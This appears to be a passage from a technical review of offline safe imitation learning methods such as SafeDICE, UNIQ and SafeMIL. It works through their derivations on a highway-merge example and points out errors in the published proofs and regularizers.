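Jang and colleagues prove a general bound in their Proposition 3.2. If m is at most ε, they state, the total variation error is at most ε/(1 + ε). Redoing the algebra turns up a sign error in the printed proof. From the formula for α̂,

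d_U − α̂ d_N = (1 − α)(d_P − m d_N)  and  1 − α̂ = (1 − α)(1 − m),

but the proof writes the second expression as (1 − α)(1 + m). That cannot be right, because the estimated probabilities would then add up to (1 − m)/(1 + m) instead of 1. With the correct sign, the estimate is (d_P − m d_N)/(1 − m), and its error is

TV(d̂_P, d_P) = m/(1 − m) × TV(d_P, d_N),

where TV is the total variation distance and d̂_P is the estimate. At the merge this is 0.077 × 0.65 = 0.05, as it should be. The error is never more than m, because d_P is at least m d_N everywhere and TV(d_P, d_N) is therefore at most 1 − m.

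The printed bound fails in a case with two actions. If the safe policy takes each action half the time and the unsafe policy always takes the second, then d_P = (0.5, 0.5), d_N = (0, 1) and m = 0.5. The estimate is (1, 0), which is off by 0.5, but the printed bound is only 1/3. The mistake has little practical effect. For m = 0.01, the printed bound is 0.0099 and the corrected one is 0.01, and the error still vanishes as m goes to zero, as Jang and colleagues conclude.

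By the corrected formula, the estimate equals d_P plus m/(1 − m) times (d_P − d_N), so it exaggerates whatever distinguishes safe drivers from unsafe ones. If the unsafe policy has a higher expected cost than the safe policy, the estimated policy is even safer than the safe one. If the unsafe policy also has a higher return, the estimated policy has a lower return than the safe one. In the merge example, the estimated policy never cuts in, even where a careful driver occasionally would.

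### Is it really hyperparameter-free?

The guarantee that α̂ is never too low holds for exact densities. In the algorithm, α̂ is the smallest value of 1/g − 1 over all steps in the archive, where g is the discriminator's output. The code also subtracts 0.00001 from this minimum, because r_α would otherwise be minus infinity at the step with the smallest value.

Because α̂ is a minimum over so many outputs, the most extreme one determines it. The correct output for cutting in is 0.69, which gives an α̂ of 0.443. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 for a single step, α̂ drops to 0.01, and the policy cuts in 31% of the time, like the clone. As the output approaches 1, α̂ approaches 0, r_α becomes zero everywhere, and SafeDICE turns into plain cloning. Ordinary noise also lowers α̂. If the estimated ratios for a hundred similar cut-ins scatter between 0.3 and 0.6, the minimum is 0.3, and a larger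 archive makes an even lower minimum more likely.

This can happen even with an accurate discriminator if the labeled demonstrations are unlike the unsafe part of the archive. Crash recordings, one of Jang and colleagues' own examples, contain skids and collisions. If these take up 1% of the time in the crash recordings and a millionth of the time in the archive, the ratio there is 0.0001, and α̂ can be no higher. (In a small gridworld where the labeled and archived unsafe behavior differed, SafeDICE nevertheless avoided the unsafe routes.)

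The discriminator can also fail in the opposite way, by memorizing the labeled recordings and giving every archived step a low score. If all the scores are below 0.5, the smallest value of 1/g − 1 is above 1. A share cannot exceed 1, so the formula for r_α is no longer valid.

The gradient penalty on Jang and colleagues' discriminator discourages extreme outputs. Li and colleagues found this penalty crucial both for their own weighted cloning and for DemoDICE. The penalty's strength is a hyperparameter, and it affects α̂ by limiting how confident the discriminator can become. But Jang and colleagues set it to 0.1 on all five of their main tasks, whereas they tuned DWBC's η for each task. "Hyperparameter-free" therefore fairly describes how they ran the method, although its result still depends on the penalty strength.

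They also tested the choice of α by running SafeDICE on Walker with α fixed at 0 and at the eight values they had tried for DWBC. Performance varied with α, and the automatic choice, α̂, did best. The comparison favors α̂ somewhat, because values above it can make the argument of the logarithm negative, which they handled by clipping. The grid was also coarse, since the nearest values tested were 0.2 and 0.4 and about 30% of the Walker archive was unsafe, if the clone's average cost reflects the mixture. The results also imply that SafeDICE would perform worse if α̂ were wrong.

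The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much unsafe behavior SafeDICE removed. If we treat each policy's average cost as a mixture of the safe and unsafe demonstrations' costs, the unsafe share fell from 30% to 4% on Walker. It fell only from 36% to 23% on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 40% to 27% on Goal, where a robot moves between targets and avoids hazards. With exact densities, SafeDICE would have removed all the unsafe behavior. An α̂ that was too low would explain the remainder, but so would ordinary cloning errors, which also raise costs.

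Seo and colleagues' DexDICE has the same flow constraint and exponential weights but avoids the subtraction. They consider the share α "notoriously hard to identify", so they use only the ranking of state-action pairs, which doesn't depend on it. At the merge, d_N/d_U is 0.25 for yielding, 0.69 for keeping speed and 2.26 for cutting in, so cutting in ranks as the least safe action whatever α is. They still need a cutoff for the ranking, which they set with demonstrations known to be safe.

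### What the flow constraint adds

Removing the flow constraint makes no difference in the exact derivation, but in Jang and colleagues' experiments on Walker, SafeDICE performed worse without it. This suggests that the constraint corrects errors in the estimated densities. SafeDICE also performed worse without the unsafe labels, as expected, since they are its only information about safety.

In a two-step example, a driver comes up behind a truck and either closes in or hangs back, so at the next step the car is either tailgating or at a safe distance. Drivers in the archive close in 40% of the time, and safe drivers do so 10% of the time. Suppose the discriminator detects tailgating and assigns the correct weights at the second step, 0.25 for tailgating and 1.5 for a safe distance. But it doesn't distinguish closing in from hanging back, so it gives both actions a weight of 1. This mistake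 is plausible because the moments before a violation often look ordinary.

Weighted cloning without the constraint closes in 40% of the time. The low weight on tailgating affects only what the policy learns to do once it is tailgating. With the constraint, the estimated target is impossible, because a car cannot close in 40% of the time and then tailgate 10% of the time. SafeDICE looks for the possible distribution nearest to it. If both steps count equally, the odds of closing in are the geometric mean of the two conflicting odds,

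p/(1 − p) = √(0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.27,

so the policy closes in 21% of the time, which is much nearer to the safe drivers' 10%. In the loss, ν does this work. It takes a low value in the tailgating state, which lowers A_ν, and with it the weight, for the action that leads there.

False alarms affect earlier actions in the same way. If the discriminator wrongly flags a harmless highway ramp, the constraint lowers the weight of every action that leads to it.

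Work on related methods suggests that a policy can do without the flow constraint. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) studies DICE methods that leave out part of the gradient when they train ν. It proves that the resulting weights violate the flow constraint and correct only the choice of action within each state. Cloning with these weights still works, and on large continuous tasks these methods outperform those that satisfy the constraint. However, the weighted average of the recorded costs no longer equals the policy's cost, so when Kim and colleagues used the weights to enforce a cost limit, the policies failed to meet it.

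SafeDICE has no recorded costs to average, but valid weights would still help check a policy before it drives. The fraction of the total weight on archived steps that involve tailgating estimates how much of its time the new policy would spend tailgating.

Enforcing the constraint requires A_ν, which contains the average of ν over possible next states, but the archive records only the next state that occurred. Kim and colleagues note that putting this single sample inside a convex function biases the result. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with ν = 1 or one with ν = −1. The average is 0, so ignoring the discount and the other terms, the action's weight should be exp(0) = 1. But recorded steps that led to the first state get a weight of 2.72 and those that led to the second get 0.37, which average 1.54. The policy therefore learns to take the action too often because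 it sometimes turned out well. In a physics simulator, the next state follows almost entirely from the current state and action, so the bias is small. In traffic, it also depends on what other drivers do, so the outcome of an action like cutting in varies more.

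## Training the policy to differ from the unsafe demonstrations

SafeDICE imitates what remains of the archive after subtracting the unsafe behavior. Hoang and colleagues object that the quality of this remainder is unknown. It still includes clumsy and distracted drivers, and even if the subtraction is perfect, the learned policy is only as safe as the average remaining driver. Their method, UNIQ, instead trains the policy to differ as much as possible from the unsafe demonstrations and uses the archive only to support that training. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) presents the newest version of this approach.

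### Why simple penalties fail

The most direct way to stay away from d_N is to maximize KL(d ‖ d_N). At the merge, this favors always yielding, the action that unsafe drivers take least often. But KL has no upper bound, which becomes a problem if we add a fourth action, stopping on the ramp, that unsafe drivers never take. Any policy that ever stops then has infinite divergence, so a policy that stops once in a thousand merges scores the same as one that always stops.

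Jang and colleagues considered adding a term that holds the policy near the archive, which means minimizing

−KL(d ‖ d_N) + β KL(d ‖ d_U).

This objective is convex if β is at least 1, because the archive term then curves upward at least as strongly as the unsafe term curves downward. Hoang and colleagues later proved the same condition for an objective with expert demonstrations in place of the archive. With β = 2, the best policy at the merge is proportional to d_U²/d_N. It yields 74% of the time, keeps speed 19% and cuts in 6%, which is fairly close to the safe policy.

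Convexity doesn't prevent the weights from becoming extremely large, however. With β = 2, each archived step gets a weight proportional to d_U/d_N. If a discriminator estimates that some harmless maneuver is 10,000 times rarer among unsafe drivers than in the archive, that maneuver gets a weight of 10,000 and the policy copies little else. SafeDICE's bounded weights avoid this.

Another simple approach is to penalize the likelihood of unsafe actions. Jang and colleagues tested a penalty modeled on DExperts, a method for language models that combines a model of preferred text with a model of non-preferred text. Their version minimizes

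−E_U[log π(a|s)] + λ E_N[log π(a|s)].

The first term is ordinary cloning of the archive, and the second lowers the probability of the labeled unsafe actions. When actions are few enough to list, the loss is the same as cloning from d_U − λ d_N, so this is subtraction again. At the merge, λ = 0.4 therefore recovers the safe policy, and the loss has no minimum for any λ above the ceiling of 0.443, as with DWBC.

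Continuous actions make an overestimate much worse. Suppose the action is a speed, safe drivers merge at 50 km/h on average and unsafe drivers at 80, so the archive averages 62. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, the penalized loss puts its center at

(62 − 80λ)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.4, this is 50 km/h, the correct speed. With λ = 0.6 it is 35 km/h, and with λ = 0.8 it is −10 km/h, so the car reverses down the ramp, which no driver in either dataset did. The penalty specifies only what the policy should avoid, and moving farther away from it keeps lowering the loss.

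Jang and colleagues saw failures of this kind. In a gridworld, they subtracted a multiple of the unsafe policy's action probabilities from the archive's, and some settings produced behavior "completely different from given demonstrations". On Walker, the best of the eight λ values they tried still gave a policy with an average cost of 173, compared with 152 for plain cloning.

### Turning avoidance into a distance

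UNIQ learns a reward R(s, a) along with the policy. This R is an invention of the training process and has no connection to the hidden task reward r. Both R and the policy minimize the same quantity:

L(π, R) = E_N[R] − E_π[R] − H(π) + ψ(R).

Here E_π is the average under the policy's occupancy distribution, and H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)] is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The regularizer ψ keeps R from growing without limit. Minimizing L over R gives low rewards to unsafe behavior and high rewards to what the policy does. Minimizing L over π moves the policy toward behavior with high rewards.

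UNIQ reverses *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a method for imitating an expert. *IQ-Learn* trains the reward to separate the expert from the policy and the policy to close that gap, so the two work against each other. UNIQ trains both to widen the gap between the policy and the unsafe demonstrations, which is why Hoang and colleagues call the problem cooperative.

To see what the joint minimization achieves, fix the policy and minimize over R alone. The terms that contain R are

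Σ R (d_N − d_π) + ψ(R),

and their minimum is −ψ*(d_π − d_N), where ψ*(x) is the largest value of Σ x R − ψ(R) over all R. (This ψ* is called the convex conjugate of ψ.) What remains is to find the policy that solves

maximize ψ*(d_π − d_N) + H(π).

The first term acts as a distance between the policy and the unsafe demonstrations. Hoang and colleagues print this result with −H(π), but the minus sign is an error introduced in the second line of their proof. It would mean that UNIQ favors less random policies, when it actually favors more random ones.

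The choice of ψ determines the distance. For example, ψ(R) = ¼ Σ R² gives the squared distance Σ (d_π − d_N)², which is at most 2, and this bound removes the problem that made KL unusable.

### What the distance rewards at the merge

Without the entropy term, the policy farthest from the unsafe demonstrations always takes the same action, because squared distance is largest at the corners of the set of possible policies. For a policy that always takes action a, the squared distance is 1 − 2 d_N(a) + 0.54, where 0.54 is the sum of the squared unsafe probabilities. This distance is 1.34 for always yielding, 1.14 for always keeping speed and 0.14 for always cutting in, while the safe policy's is only 0.70.

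So the best policy by this measure always yields, but only because unsafe drivers yield least often. The calculation does not use safe drivers' behavior. With the entropy term added, the policy yields 73% of the time, keeps speed 21% of the time and cuts in 6% of the time. This resembles the safe policy only by coincidence. A stronger entropy term would push all three actions toward one third each, and the policy would then cut in more often than the archive's drivers do.

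Always yielding is prudent if a violation is far worse than a delay and yielding is a safe fallback, but neither condition is guaranteed. In heavy traffic, a driver who always yields may never merge. If drivers can also stop dead on the ramp, that action scores 1.54, higher than yielding, because unsafe drivers never do it. The score can therefore favor an unsafe action just because unsafe drivers rarely take it.

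The larger problem is that unsafe drivers also do many sensible things. The label covers a whole recording, so increasing the policy's distance from the unsafe demonstrations also pushes it away from lane-keeping and steady progress toward a destination. If most of the recorded violators were driving downtown, a policy could increase its distance from their demonstrations just by driving out of town. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe trajectories may contain good actions and leave extracting them to future work.

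In one of their experiments, a button-pressing task, avoiding the unsafe demonstrations greatly reduced the return. The unsafe demonstrations had nearly twice the return of the safe ones. UNIQ's policy had a return of 8.8 and a cost of 12 with the safest archive they tried, while a policy trained only on safe demonstrations had a return of 16.4 and a cost of 29. Whether the lower cost justifies the lower return depends on the cost limit, which was 25 in this task.

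*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier method, does not face this problem because it uses a known task reward. The agent maximizes this reward, which keeps it working on the task, while also maximizing the divergence between the states it visits and those a bad demonstrator visits. Without a reward, any information about the task has to come from the archive.

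### Replacing the reward and policy with one Q-function

Hoang and colleagues don't train R and π separately. They use a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total discounted R, plus the entropy of later actions, that follows from taking action a in state s. For any fixed R, the policy appears in L only through −E_π[R] − H(π). Minimizing this is a standard problem, and its solution is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),  where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

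The reward can also be read off from Q:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

Since the largest possible value of E_π[R] + H(π) is (1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[V(s)], only a minimization over Q remains:

F(Q) = E_N[R] − (1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[V(s)] + ψ(R).

Garg and colleagues proved that the corresponding objective in IQ-Learn is concave, so maximizing it gives a single best solution. The first two terms of UNIQ's objective F are also concave in Q, but the regularizer can be convex. Hoang and colleagues state that F is neither convex nor concave, so UNIQ lacks IQ-Learn's guarantee.

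This can matter even at the merge. If we double the weight of the squared distance relative to the entropy, F has two minima. At one, the policy yields 98% of the time, and at the other, it keeps speed 96% of the time. The first has the lower loss, but gradient descent that starts near the second will stay there. Two training runs on the same data could therefore produce quite different policies, though both would rarely cut in.

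### A problem with the printed regularizer

For their implementation, Hoang and colleagues print ψ(t) = t − t² and say that they follow Garg and colleagues. This function doesn't meet the conditions in their own derivation. It has to be convex, but its second derivative is −2, so it is concave. Their main text also requires it to be non-decreasing, and it decreases for every t above ½. (Their proof says "non-increasing" at this point, but the argument needs the condition in the main text.)

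With this ψ, the training loss has no minimum. For cutting in at the merge, d_N/d_U = 2.26, so a reward of R contributes 2.26R + R − R² to the loss before weighting by how often the action occurs. This is −133 at R = −10 and −10,326 at R = −100, and it keeps falling without limit as R decreases. The distance ψ* is therefore infinite for every policy, including the unsafe one.

The printed t − t² probably comes from confusing the regularizer ψ with a related function, φ. Garg and colleagues write their regularizer as ψ(t) = t − φ(t), where φ is concave. If φ(t) is t − t², which is a valid choice, the regularizer is ψ(t) = t², a squared penalty of the kind Garg and colleagues pair with the χ² distance. The policies in Hoang and colleagues' experiments learned their tasks to some degree, which would be surprising if the program had minimized the printed loss.

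The function t² is convex, but it isn't non-decreasing either, because it decreases for negative t. The derivation doesn't need ψ to be non-decreasing. Once R is fixed, ψ(R) is a constant, so the best policy has the exponential form above for any ψ. The calculations below use ψ(t) = t².

### How UNIQ uses the archive

The term E_N[R] is an average over unsafe behavior, and the learner has only a few unsafe demonstrations to estimate it from. Hoang and colleagues rewrite it as an average over the archive:

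E_N[R] = E_U[τ R],  where τ(s, a) = d_N(s, a)/d_U(s, a).

They estimate τ with two networks, μ_1 and μ_2, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Training maximizes

E_U[log(μ_2 (1 − μ_1))] + E_N[log(μ_1 (1 − μ_2))].

The logarithms split this into two separate problems. μ_1 learns exactly what SafeDICE's discriminator learns, while μ_2 learns the reverse and gives high scores to archived behavior. With ideal training, the ratio μ_1/μ_2 equals τ. For cutting in, that is 0.69/0.31, or about 2.26.

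The second network is redundant in theory, since μ_2 should equal 1 − μ_1, but in practice it may provide some protection against errors in μ_1. If μ_1 wrongly rises to 0.99 for a cut-in while μ_2 stays at 0.31, the estimated ratio is 0.99/0.31, or 3.2. A single discriminator with the same error would give 0.99/0.01, or 99.

The Q-function then minimizes

E_U[τ R + ψ(R)] − (1 − γ) E_{ρ_0}[V(s)].

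The exponential formula defines a policy, but Hoang and colleagues warn that offline training tends to overestimate Q for actions outside the data. In their comparison on four tasks, policies taken directly from Q fluctuated more during training. They therefore train the policy to imitate the actions in the archive, weighting each by exp(Q − V). If the archive never contains a dangerous action, such as stopping dead on the ramp, the policy has no example of it to copy.

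### Whether the result depends on the archive

Hoang and colleagues say that the correction τ makes the outcome of training "independent of the quality of the unlabeled policy", which they count as an advantage over SafeDICE. The 2025 abstract similarly describes training with unlabeled data as "unbiased". This is true of the first term of the loss if τ is accurate, because E_U[τ R] then equals E_N[R] for any archive that contains every kind of unsafe action in the demonstrations.

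But the rest of the method still depends on the archive. To begin with, the loss averages ψ(R) over archived steps, which changes the distance to

¼ Σ (d_π − d_N)²/d_U.

Dividing by d_U gives more weight to differences in actions that the archive rarely contains. Without entropy, this changes the farthest policy at the merge. That policy always keeps speed if the unsafe share is below 44% and always yields if the share is higher.

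The cloned policy also depends on how often each action occurs in the archive. Hoang and colleagues show that weighted cloning recovers exp(Q − V) exactly, but they count every possible action once. The algorithm counts each action as often as it occurs in the archive, so the cloned policy is proportional to π_U(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)), where π_U is the policy learned by unweighted cloning. The formula for V given for the implementation also sums over archived actions. If common actions enter that sum more often, this replaces the entropy term with −KL(π ‖ π_U), which penalizes the policy for departing from the archive's behavior.

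The table shows the policy that this version would learn at the merge, given exact densities. The rows differ only in the proportions of safe and unsafe drivers.

| Unsafe share, α | Archive: cut in | UNIQ: yield | UNIQ: keep speed | UNIQ: cut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

UNIQ always cuts in less often than the archive does, but its rate rises from 2% to 42% as the archive gets worse. SafeDICE, with exact densities, would learn the same policy in all three cases, one that never cuts in, because the unsafe share drops out of its estimate. On this idealized example, then, the claimed advantage runs the other way. (SafeDICE does still depend on how well the safe drivers drive.)

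Experiments also show that the archive matters to UNIQ. Hoang and colleagues combined 1,600 trajectories from an unsafe policy with 1,600, 400 or 100 from a safe one. As the number of safe trajectories fell, UNIQ's average cost rose on all four navigation tasks. When a simulated car had to drive to a series of goals, for example, the cost rose from 15 to 31 to 53. SafeDICE's cost also rose, and it was higher than UNIQ's in every case. Errors in the estimated densities, which the merge calculation leaves out, probably hurt SafeDICE more.

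Hoang and colleagues also tried pure avoidance, training the Q-function on the unsafe demonstrations alone. The results were inconsistent, and they conclude that this version fails to learn a correct policy without the desirable trajectories in the archive. The merge example would lead us to expect this, since differing from unsafe drivers does little to determine how to drive.

Both methods can still learn bad behavior from the archive if the labeled demonstrations don't include it. Suppose some archived drivers stop dead on the ramp, but the labeled demonstrations show only dangerous cut-ins. SafeDICE would keep the stops and copy them about as often as the remaining drivers make them. UNIQ would give the stops a positive reward because they don't resemble the behavior it has learned to avoid. Hoang and colleagues' worry about the quality of the remainder therefore also applies to their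 own method, UNIQ.

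## Learning a cost by comparing unsafe trajectories with unlabeled ones

DWBC, SafeDICE and UNIQ all compare how often single steps occur in the unsafe demonstrations and in the archive. But the labels apply to whole recordings, so in the earlier red-light example a step classifier trains on all nine minutes as unsafe driving, including the first eight, which were lawful. It can learn that those eight minutes are ordinary only from the many similar minutes in the archive, and with 10 or 50 unsafe demonstrations it may not learn this well.

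Comparing whole recordings doesn't require labels on individual steps. The learner gives every step a cost, and the total for an unsafe recording only has to be higher than the total for an archived one. A cost of 1 for running the light and 0 for everything else achieves this. Adding a cost for ordinary driving doesn't help, because it raises both totals by about the same amount. The comparison can therefore single out the violation. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong et al., 2025) also works with whole trajectories. It trains a classifier on desirable and undesirable trajectories, then trains a policy that aims to produce desirable ones.

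### Ranking the archive above the unsafe demonstrations

The simplest method of this type comes from preference-based learning, which infers a reward from rankings. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX for demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward whose total is higher for higher-ranked trajectories, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. *TROFI* (2025), an offline method, learns its reward the same way.

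Offline safe imitation learning has no such ranking, so Jang and colleagues construct one by assuming that every unlabeled trajectory is better than every unsafe one. They call this baseline PPL, for preference-based policy learning, and Burnwal and colleagues call it T-REX-WBC in SafeMIL. If R(i) is the total learned reward of an unlabeled trajectory i and R(j) that of an unsafe trajectory j, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

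−log[exp R(i)/(exp R(i) + exp R(j))] = log(1 + exp(R(j) − R(i))).

The loss is 0.69 when the totals are equal, 0.13 when the unlabeled trajectory's total is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. The policy then learns by behavior cloning on the archive, weighting each step by the learned reward R(s, a).

At the merge, where a recording is a single action, the best reward has a simple form. Take a pair with one yield and one cut-in. The odds that the yield came from the archive and the cut-in from the unsafe set, instead of the reverse, are (0.40 × 0.70) to (0.31 × 0.10), or about 9 to 1. The loss is smallest when exp(R(yield) − R(cut in)) equals these odds. For all three actions together, this gives

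R = log(d_U/d_N) + constant,

which is 1.39 for yielding, 0.37 for keeping speed and −0.81 for cutting in, plus the constant.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so it doesn't determine the constant added to the reward, but the cloning weights depend on that constant. With a constant of 0.81, the policy never cuts in. With 2, it cuts in 15% of the time, and with 10, 27% of the time, nearly as often as the archive's drivers. With 0, cutting in has a negative weight and the cloning loss has no minimum. The formulas for the baseline in both papers put no limits on R.

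This could be one reason the baseline's results vary so much. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the average cost on Walker from 152 with plain cloning to 128. On Cartpole, where a cart must swing up a pole, it raised the cost from 184 to 230 and lowered the normalized return from 100 to 84.

### When both trajectories in a pair are unsafe

Jang and colleagues object that the archive also contains unsafe trajectories, which the baseline learns to prefer along with the safe ones. If α is 0.4, 40% of the pairs compare two unsafe trajectories. The archived trajectory will be the more dangerous one in roughly half of these, so about 20% of all pairs are in the wrong order.

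The objection is weaker than it sounds. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, studied what happens when a learner ranks one class against a mixture of both. Let e be a score's true ranking error, meaning the chance that it puts a random unsafe trajectory and a random safe one in the wrong order. When archived trajectories take the place of the safe ones, the error becomes

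(1 − α) e + α/2.

The second term is the same for every score, because any score gets half of the unsafe-unsafe pairs wrong. So the score that best separates the unsafe demonstrations from the archive also best separates unsafe trajectories from safe ones. With α = 0.4, a perfect score has an error of 20% on the mixed pairs, and one that gets 10% of the unsafe-safe pairs wrong has an error of 26%. The unsafe-unsafe pairs make the differences between scores smaller but don't change their ranking.

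This proof counts wrongly ordered pairs, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) warns that treating all unlabeled examples as the other class has a real effect unless the labeled class is rare among them. With the Bradley-Terry loss, two unsafe trajectories whose scores differ by m contribute an average of

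½[log(1 + exp(m)) + log(1 + exp(−m))]

over the two possible orders. This is smallest at m = 0, so these pairs push all unsafe trajectories toward the same score and blur the difference between mild and severe violations. With exact densities, the ranking of actions still comes out right. The best reward rises with d_U/d_N, and therefore with d_P/d_N.

Experiments also suggest that learning from rankings can work even when the rankings are fairly noisy. Brown and colleagues swapped neighbors in a ranked list of Hopper trajectories, and T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When they used human rankings of Atari games, which matched the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of eight games. In a gridworld where the archive contained both safe and unsafe routes, Jang and colleagues' own PPL baseline avoided the unsafe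 route completely. On Walker, PPL worked about as well as SafeDICE when the labeled set was large, but its performance was sensitive to the number of unsafe demonstrations.

### Comparing bags of trajectories

Burnwal and colleagues address the objection with SafeMIL, which compares groups of trajectories. The method borrows from multiple instance learning, in which the learner has labels only for "bags" of examples, and a bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive.

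SafeMIL groups whole trajectories into bags, rather than treating each trajectory as a bag of steps that is unsafe if at least one step is. Each bag contains K trajectories, sampled with replacement from either D_N or D_U. A bag from D_N holds only unsafe trajectories, while a bag from D_U probably holds at least one safe trajectory if K is large enough.

The score of a bag B is the average discounted cost of its trajectories,

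S(B) = (1/K) Σ_{trajectories in B} Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t),

where ĉ is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1. Training samples an unsafe bag B_N and an unlabeled bag B_U and minimizes

log(1 + exp(S(B_U) − S(B_N))).

With K = 1, this is the baseline's ranking loss, written for a discounted cost instead of a reward.

### Why larger bags should help

Burnwal and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the probability that a bag of K unlabeled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory. If a fraction α of the archive is unsafe, all K draws are unsafe with probability α^K, so the bag contains a safe one with probability 1 − α^K. When only 10% of the archive is safe, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57 for a bag of 8 and 0.999999 for a bag of 128.

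According to their Theorem 1, the unsafe bag scores higher than the unlabeled one with this same probability, assuming that unsafe trajectories have similar costs. The one-step proof is that a safe trajectory in the unlabeled bag puts that bag's score below the unsafe bag's. This is true if all unsafe trajectories have exactly the same cost. If their costs are only similar, one safe trajectory among 128 barely changes the average, and chance differences among the other 127 can easily outweigh that change.

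The theorem can be far off. For example, suppose each safe trajectory has a cost of 10, and unsafe ones have a mean cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 30. As before, 10% of the archive is safe.

| Bag size K | Probability by Theorem 1 | Probability that the unsafe bag costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 0.999999 | 0.98 |

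The theorem underestimates how often small bags are ordered correctly, because two unsafe bags are still put in the right order half the time. It overestimates how often large bags are ordered correctly.

A sounder argument for bags looks at averages. If C_P and C_N are the average costs of safe and unsafe trajectories, the expected gap between the two bag scores is

C_N − [(1 − α) C_P + α C_N] = (1 − α)(C_N − C_P).

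This gap is the safe share times the cost difference, or 0.1 × 90 = 9 in the example. It doesn't depend on K, but the sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The standard deviation of the difference between the bags is about 49 for K = 1, 17 for K = 8 and 4.4 for K = 128, so a gap of 9 stands out reliably only with the largest bags. Unsafe trajectories don't need to have similar costs, as long as the labeled ones have a higher average cost than the archive.

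But a larger K can't remove the noise from having few labels. SafeMIL's experiments used 50 unsafe demonstrations, so a bag of 128 repeats many of them. With a standard deviation of 30, the average cost of 50 demonstrations is typically off by 30/√50, or about 4, whatever the bag size.

### The cost function that large bags produce

As K grows, the bag scores settle at their expected values, and training can lower the loss only by widening the gap between them. For full trajectories, that gap is

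(1/(1 − γ)) Σ ĉ (d_N − d_U) = ((1 − α)/(1 − γ)) Σ ĉ (d_N − d_P).

Since ĉ lies between 0 and 1, the gap is widest when ĉ is close to 1 wherever d_N is larger than d_P and close to 0 everywhere else. The unsafe share α only scales the gap, so the best cost function is the same for any α below 1. This is an advantage over DWBC and SafeDICE, which both need a value for α.

At the merge, the best costs are 0 for yielding, 0 for keeping speed and 1 for cutting in. With K = 1 they would be similar, at 0, 0.20 and 1. For a single step, the score difference lies between −1 and 1, where the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly linear, so applying the loss to averaged scores gives almost the same result as averaging the losses of separate pairs.

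An all-or-nothing cost ignores how strong the evidence is. Suppose unsafe drivers spend 55% of their time downtown and safe drivers 50%, while unsafe drivers spend 0.1% of their time running red lights and safe drivers none. Both behaviors then get a cost near 1. Downtown driving also contributes 50 times as much to the gap (0.05 against 0.001), so training probably raises its cost first. The ratio d_N/d_U, which DWBC and SafeDICE use, distinguishes the two clearly, since it is 1.06 for downtown driving and 2.5 for running red lights when α is 0.4. SafeMIL should therefore work best when violations take up much of an unsafe recording, as they can in tasks with a speed limit.

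### Training on short segments

In practice, SafeMIL fills its bags with short segments instead of full trajectories, mainly to save computation and to get more training examples from a few demonstrations. Burnwal and colleagues use segments of 5 steps for tasks with a speed limit and 10 steps for navigation tasks.

Using short segments also keeps discounting from nearly erasing costs late in a trajectory, because the discount restarts at each segment's first step. If a car records 10 steps per second and runs a red light eight minutes into the drive, the violation comes at step 4,800. Over the whole trajectory, SafeMIL's discount factor of 0.99 would multiply its cost by 0.99⁴⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹, leaving it with almost no effect on the total.

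The drawback is that many segments from unsafe recordings show nothing unsafe. If we cut the nine-minute drive into one-minute segments, only one in nine contains the violation. With α = 0.4 and no violations in safe recordings, 4.4% of archived segments contain one. If we compare two single segments, the one from an unsafe recording has the higher cost 11% of the time, the archived one has the higher cost 4% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If we compare bags of 128 segments, the unsafe bag contains more violations about 97% of the time. Bags therefore help more with mislabeled segments than with the objection about unsafe-unsafe pairs, which was already weak.

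Brown and colleagues also train on segments and accept the noisy labels to get more examples. This worked on most of their tasks, but on Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained with a reward learned from short segments scored no points. They had to use full trajectories with some frames left out.

### From costs to a policy

Once it has a cost function, SafeMIL could discard every archived trajectory above some cost threshold and clone the rest. It instead keeps them all and weights each by

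exp(−Ĉ/β),

where Ĉ is the trajectory's total discounted ĉ and β, which Burnwal and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight falls. Adding a constant to every ĉ multiplies the weights of equally long trajectories by the same factor, so the undetermined constant that troubles the ranking baseline doesn't matter here.

At the merge, a cut-in gets a weight of exp(−2), or 0.14, and the other actions get 1. The policy yields 55% of the time, keeps speed 40% and cuts in 6%, which is close to the safe policy. This result depends on both β and the archive. With β = 1, the policy would cut in 14% of the time. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the costs would be the same, but the policy would cut in 15% of the time. SafeMIL learns the costs without estimating the unsafe share, but the right β still depends on that share.

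The weights become extreme on long trajectories. The discounted sum over 1,000 steps can reach almost 100, so raising the average step cost by 0.01 cuts a trajectory's weight to about a seventh.

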